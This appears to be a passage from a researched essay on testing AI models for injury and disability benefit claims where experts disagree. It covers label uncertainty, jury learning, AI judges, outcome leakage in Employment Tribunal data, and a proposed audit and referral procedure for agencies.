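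At least a quarter of the cases were significantly uncertain. A model's accuracy across the whole dataset could vary by up to 4% depending on which set of probabilities the researchers used. The older method, scoring against one answer, typically overstated performance.

The same idea works for yes-or-no claims. Suppose three of five physicians say that work caused an injury. If the developer starts with no preference for either answer and treats the five as a random sample, there is a 66% chance that most such physicians would say yes. The model then gets 0.66 of a mark for answering yes and 0.34 for answering no. If the developer trusts the physicians enough to count each opinion twice, the mark for yes rises to 0.73. Stutz and colleagues recommend trying a range of trust values because nobody knows the right one.

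The method assumes that the patient has one true condition and that each expert's opinion is separate evidence about it. This makes it risky for contested claims. It can measure uncertainty only among the people on the panel, so if all five physicians work for insurers and all say no, it gives "no" a certainty of 98%, even if most treating physicians would have said yes.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, do not assume a single truth. They ask what share of people would agree with the model's answer. Each person has a *primary label*, the answer they would give most often if they judged the same item many times, and the method tries to remove momentary slips from it. If people contradict themselves on a repeated item with probability *d*, the chance that any one answer is a slip is

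*p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*d*)) / 2,

and for yes-or-no questions the corrected share of people who say yes is

(observed share − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*).

For example, if adjudicators who see a file twice change their answer 18% of the time, *p* is 10%. If 70% of them allowed a particular claim, the corrected share is (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 75%. A model that allows the claim gets 0.75 of a mark.

When the labels of people who disagreed with the majority also count, even a model that always gives the most popular answer cannot get a perfect score. Models that detect toxic online comments had reached an AUC of 0.95 against majority labels. Gordon and colleagues calculated that a model matching every majority label would reach only 0.73 with the dissenting labels included.

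A website that moderates toxic comments arguably needs to know people's opinions, but the share of adjudicators who would agree is a weaker guide for a claim, because most of them can be wrong about what caused an injury. The method also cannot detect whether a model's answers favour one side. If the two panels in the 200-claim audit have equal weight, every disputed claim earns the model half a mark whichever answer it gives. The model therefore scores (133 + 30) / 200 = 81.5%, out of a possible 85%, whether its answers match the agency's in all 60 disputes or in none. An agency that reports an adjusted score also needs to report how the model resolved the disputes.

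### Choosing the jury

Equal weights for the two panels are themselves a choice. *Jury learning* makes the developer state this choice openly. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained a model on 107,620 social media comments to predict how each of 17,280 individual raters would judge a new comment. The user describes a jury, such as six women and six men. The software draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each member's answer, and reports

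verdict = median over juries of (average predicted answer of the jury's members).

It also reports how many of the juries would have decided differently. Eighteen moderators of online communities designed their own juries, which had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset's mix of raters would have supplied. Using the moderators' juries changed 14% of the results.

An agency could make up the jury from treating physicians and insurers' experts. Suppose the model predicts that 80% of treating physicians and 20% of experts would find a certain claimant unable to work. On average, a jury with six of each would split evenly. With eight treating physicians and four experts, 60% would find the claimant unable to work, and with the numbers reversed, 40% would. The method can't determine which jury is right, so its verdict is correct only relative to the jury chosen. In a public benefit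 scheme, the legislature or the courts should make that choice, not the developer.

Jury learning is more useful for finding claims whose outcome depends heavily on who decides. If moving two jury seats from one side to the other reverses the result, a person should look at the claim.

The method needs many ratings from physicians on both sides, who must rate similar files. In the black lung program, employers and miners have reason to contest different films, so a model could learn a difference between films as if it were a difference between readers. Gordon and colleagues note that taking the median over many juries protects against wrong predictions about a few jurors, but not against errors that affect most of them. A predicted opinion is also not a medical opinion, because the physician has never seen the claimant.

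### AI judges and questions with two reasonable answers

Because physicians' time is expensive, an agency may want one language model to grade another's work. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines how to test such AI judges when more than one rating is reasonable. Raters must either pick one answer (*forced choice*) or mark every answer that seems reasonable (*response set* rating).

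Ten physicians might split six to four on whether a job worsened an injury. Under forced choice, where each physician must pick one answer, this split could mean that six firmly believe yes and four firmly believe no, or that all ten consider both answers defensible. Response sets distinguish these cases by letting each physician select every answer they consider defensible. An AI judge that accepts either answer would agree with all ten physicians in the second case and none in the first.

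Response sets allow an item to have several correct ratings. That assumption is sensible when the instructions are vague, but less so for a question of fact, where a physician who marks both answers may not know which is true. A claim also needs a single outcome. If both answers are reasonable, the legal rule on who has to prove the case determines who wins, so developers should not let the outcome depend on which answer the model tends to give.

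An AI judge can also give the same response different ratings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when several models each rated the same response ten times, with some randomness allowed in the output, at least one rating in five differed from the model's own most common rating. Turning off the randomness would make the ratings repeatable but would not make a borderline rating any more accurate.

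### What wrong labels mean for one claimant

A model's average score tells a claimant little about their own case. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, propose a measure for individuals called *regret*:

regret = 1 if the model looks right but is wrong, or looks wrong but is right; otherwise 0.

A prediction "looks right" when it matches the recorded label. With yes-or-no labels, regret is 1 when the recorded label is wrong and 0 otherwise. A person's expected regret therefore equals the probability that their label is wrong, whichever model the developer trains.

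Suppose an agency decides 1,000 claims, and its only errors are 60 of its 600 denials. A model that reproduces all 1,000 decisions looks perfect but wrongly denies 60 people. Nobody can tell which 60, so all 600 denied claimants face what Nagaraj and colleagues call a "lottery of mistakes".

They tested this on five medical datasets by treating the labels as true, then changing some positive ones to negative. In the data on patient deaths, they changed 40% of the positive labels. A standard correction for unreliable labels reduced the model's true error rate from 33.2% to 19.4%, but regret stayed at 19.5%. The correction was still worthwhile because the share of predictions that looked right but were wrong fell from 17.3% to 5.8%.

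Nagaraj and colleagues also estimate which predictions are most doubtful. They create many plausible corrected versions of the data, each with different labels reversed, and train a model on each. They treat the cases that these models often get wrong as doubtful. Withholding predictions for those cases left fewer errors among the rest than using the model's ordinary confidence to decide which predictions to withhold.

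The method assumes that every case has a true answer and that the developer knows how often, and for which kinds of case, the labels are wrong. Disability agencies don't know these error rates. In studies of US Social Security, estimates of the share of wrong denials range from 22.5% to about 60%. An agency could repeat the calculation with several rates from this range and treat a prediction as dependable only if it holds under all of them.

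### Testing for leakage at the UK Employment Tribunal

Each of these scores is misleading if the model's input reveals the outcome. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) tested for such leakage in decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes about dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages. These aren't injury claims, but they present a familiar problem because the available text comes from judgments written after the case was decided.

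A language model, DeepSeek, extracted 32,030 outcomes (win, loss or other) from the judgments as training labels. For the test, a human expert read the full judgments for another 1,128 claims and labelled their outcomes. The models that predicted outcomes were given only a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts. Two law PhD students who specialised in employment law made predictions from the same information.

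The best model based its predictions on 5,000 three-word phrases. DeepSeek identified 200 of them, such as "claimant failed to", as likely to reveal the outcome. Watson and colleagues then compared models with and without those phrases. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, where 100 is perfect.

| Who or what made the prediction | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
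| Human experts with the same information | about 51 |
| Model trained and tested on all phrases | 62.27 |
| Model trained only on the 200 revealing phrases | 56.07 |
| Model trained on all phrases, with the 200 removed from the test | 60.85 |
| Model retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.62 |

Predictions from the 200 phrases alone beat the human experts, so a high score on this kind of text is poor evidence of legal reasoning. Yet the retrained model lost only 0.65 points without those phrases. Watson and colleagues conclude that the text contains other useful information about who will win. That may be true, but some leakage could also remain, because a summary drawn from a judgment mostly contains facts the judge chose to mention, and removing phrases doesn't change which facts the judge chose.

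The list of revealing phrases is also contested. A law professor and a PhD candidate checked 30 phrases and agreed on 73% of them, while DeepSeek agreed with the professor on only 53%. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is also part of the ordinary name for a claim about unpaid wages, so a claimant would know it before any hearing.

In the comparison with people, the students had the same information as the model, but the model had learned from 32,030 outcomes. The students' instructions suggested spending about a minute and a half on each claim. The comparison shows that the model can extract more from a short summary than an expert does in a quick reading, but not that it would outperform a lawyer who had the whole file.

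Agencies are in a better position than these researchers because they hold the original claim files. They can test a model on documents that existed before the decision, which is cleaner than trying to find and delete every revealing phrase.

### Two studies from 2026 in occupational health

Vella, Senia and colleagues (2026), in *Application of large language models as decision support tools in occupational health*, compared an AI service, Perplexity Pro, with a company physician at an Italian firm that builds and maintains electrical networks. Both judged whether 134 workers were fit for their jobs. The physician found 96 fit, 27 fit with limitations such as no heavy lifting, and 11 fit on condition of more frequent check-ups. The AI's answers matched the physician's for all 134 workers (kappa = 1.00).

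This is an impressive match, but the reference standard was essentially one physician. That physician discussed the evaluations with two colleagues, and Vella and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure agreement between independent physicians. So nobody knows how often a second physician would have reached the same answers. In most of the studies of work capacity, agreement between physicians was far lower than this match.

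The cases may have been easy, or the records may have contained the answers. The physician had looked after the company's workers for more than three years, and the study included only people who had worked there for at least three. If their records listed earlier restrictions, the AI could have copied them. Repeating the test without those entries would show whether it did. The physician found nobody unfit for work, so the study cannot show how the AI handles such cases, which involve the decision that matters most to a worker.

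The AI and the physician did differ on a task with less obvious answers, choosing medical tests for each type of job. The physician listed more tests for six of the eight types, including alcohol, drug or tetanus checks based on national rules and knowledge of the sites. Vella and colleagues conclude that AI can reliably support standardised decisions in occupational health, but their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the AI reproduced one physician's fitness judgments at one company.

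*Large Language Models for Clinical Data Extraction in Workplace Injury Rehabilitation* (Shah, Abel and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for a study of workers' compensation records in Ontario, Canada. The researchers plan to test whether language models can extract facts such as diagnosis, pain score and return-to-work status from 50 medical charts. By August 2026 they had not opened a chart or applied for ethical approval, so only the study's design can be assessed.

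Three people will independently extract the same facts from each chart, measure their agreement, and settle differences by discussion. This process provides a good reference standard for facts written in the chart. The people and the models will use the same documents, and both must record "not documented" when a fact is missing, which prevents missing information from being mistaken for a finding. The researchers will also reserve 15 charts for the final test.

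The plan is less suitable for contested facts. One possible rule for conflicting chart entries is to take the latest value before discharge. If two clinicians disagreed about how much a patient could lift, only one number would remain, and a model could score perfectly without anyone learning that they disagreed. Keeping both entries, with names and dates, would avoid this.

Fifteen charts is also a very small sample. If a model is right about a yes-or-no fact in 12 of them, its accuracy is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 93%. Comparisons between groups of workers will be even less certain. And because every chart belongs to a worker with an approved claim, the study cannot show how well the models read the files of workers whose claims were refused. Shah and colleagues describe the study as a pilot, and it would be a mistake to use its results to justify automated decisions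 on claims.

### A test procedure for an agency

An agency could test a model in the following order, stopping to fix any problem before it goes on.

1. Write down what the model will do and which question it will answer. A tool that finds evidence needs a different reference standard from one that predicts whether work caused a disease.
2. Choose the moment when staff would use the model and remove every later document from the test files. Keep all of a claimant's files in either the training data or the test. If the model may have read published decisions during its training, use claims decided after that training ended.
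3. Test for leakage. Train a version on suspicious phrases alone and another without them, and give experts the same input as the model.
4. Draw a random sample of claims that includes allowances and refusals that nobody appealed. Ask reviewers from both sides, and some with no ties to either, to decide each claim without seeing the original decision or one another's answers. Record their findings of fact separately from their verdicts, and let them say when both verdicts are reasonable. Show them some files again months later.
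5. Score each reviewer against the others, then score the model against the same answers.
6. Report the model's results separately for agreed and disputed claims, with the share of disputes it resolves for each side. Break these results down by medical condition and by group of claimants.
7. Get outside evidence, such as new medical examinations, on a random sample of the disputed claims and some of the agreed ones.
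8. Retrain the model with other reasonable treatments of missing and doubtful labels, since models with equal scores can disagree about individuals, as they did for cardiac arrest patients. Run each file several times, and list the claims whose answer changes.
9. Set rules for when the model gives an answer, shows a disagreement or passes the claim to a person. Then try the whole system on a random half of new claims and compare decisions, appeals and waiting times with the other half.

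Step 5 scores each reviewer against a reference standard that leaves out that reviewer's own answers. Otherwise, reviewers would be scored partly against themselves. Three people who answered by tossing coins would each agree with their own majority vote 75% of the time. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses this leave-one-out method to compare AI models with individual dermatologists. The comparison required complete answers from all three dermatologists, among other conditions, and only 78 of the 716 available cases qualified. The dermatologists were less confident, on average, about those 78 cases than about the 240 removed in the last round of selection. An agency that excludes many claims in this way should check whether the remaining ones still resemble its ordinary caseload.

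The procedure is expensive. If four reviewers spend an hour on each of 200 claims, step 4 takes 800 hours before anyone reviews a file a second time. An agency could reduce the cost by testing only the types of claim it plans to use the model for. It should not save money by using appeal reversals as the sample, because that would leave out workers who won their claims initially and so never appealed.

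When reviewers accept the same facts but judge them differently, the model should show the disagreement. For example, the adjudicator might see that, on similar files, most treating physicians found the claimant unable to work and most insurers' experts did not. The model's confidence therefore has to reflect the split in individual opinions, not just the majority answer. If 60% of physicians find the claimant unable to work on every file of a certain type, a model that predicts the majority answer can correctly report 100% confidence, and the adjudicator would not know that 40% of physicians disagree.

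*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) instead adjusts confidence to match the spread of labels, which gives 60% in this example. This improved results on photographs of skin conditions, but the researchers had to simulate the nine dermatologists for each image. The simulated disagreement depended only on the diagnosis, not on how clear the image was, so real claim files would be a harder test.

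A model can also give more than one answer. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) uses expert opinions to build a set of possible diagnoses for each patient. The developer adjusts the threshold for including an answer until the sets contain the experts' answers at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If the set for a yes-or-no claim contains both answers, the adjudicator knows that the model could not rule out either.

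The model should pass the claim to a person, without a recommendation, in at least four situations: the file lacks evidence that the decision requires, the dispute is about the meaning of the law, the answer changes between repeated runs or between reasonable versions of the model, or the agency has no independent evidence for that type of claim. In the last situation, even a high confidence score may reflect only that the agency has always refused such claims.

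The 200-claim audit gives an idea of what referral could achieve. The model has to predict which new claims the two sides would dispute. Suppose it correctly refers 48 of the 60 disputed claims and unnecessarily refers 20 of the 140 agreed ones. It then decides 132 claims, 12 of them disputed. If it matches both sides on 114 of the 120 agreed claims and matches the agency on 10 of the 12 disputed ones, it scores 94% against the agency and 88% against the claimants' panel. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 20 points to 6, but a person has to decide 68 claims, about a third of the total.

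The 68 referred cases include most of the difficult ones, and the adjudicators who receive them may favour the agency as much as the model did. The agency should therefore score their decisions against the same two panels. It should also compare how long referred claimants wait, because a slow decision can harm a worker without wages, even if it is correct.
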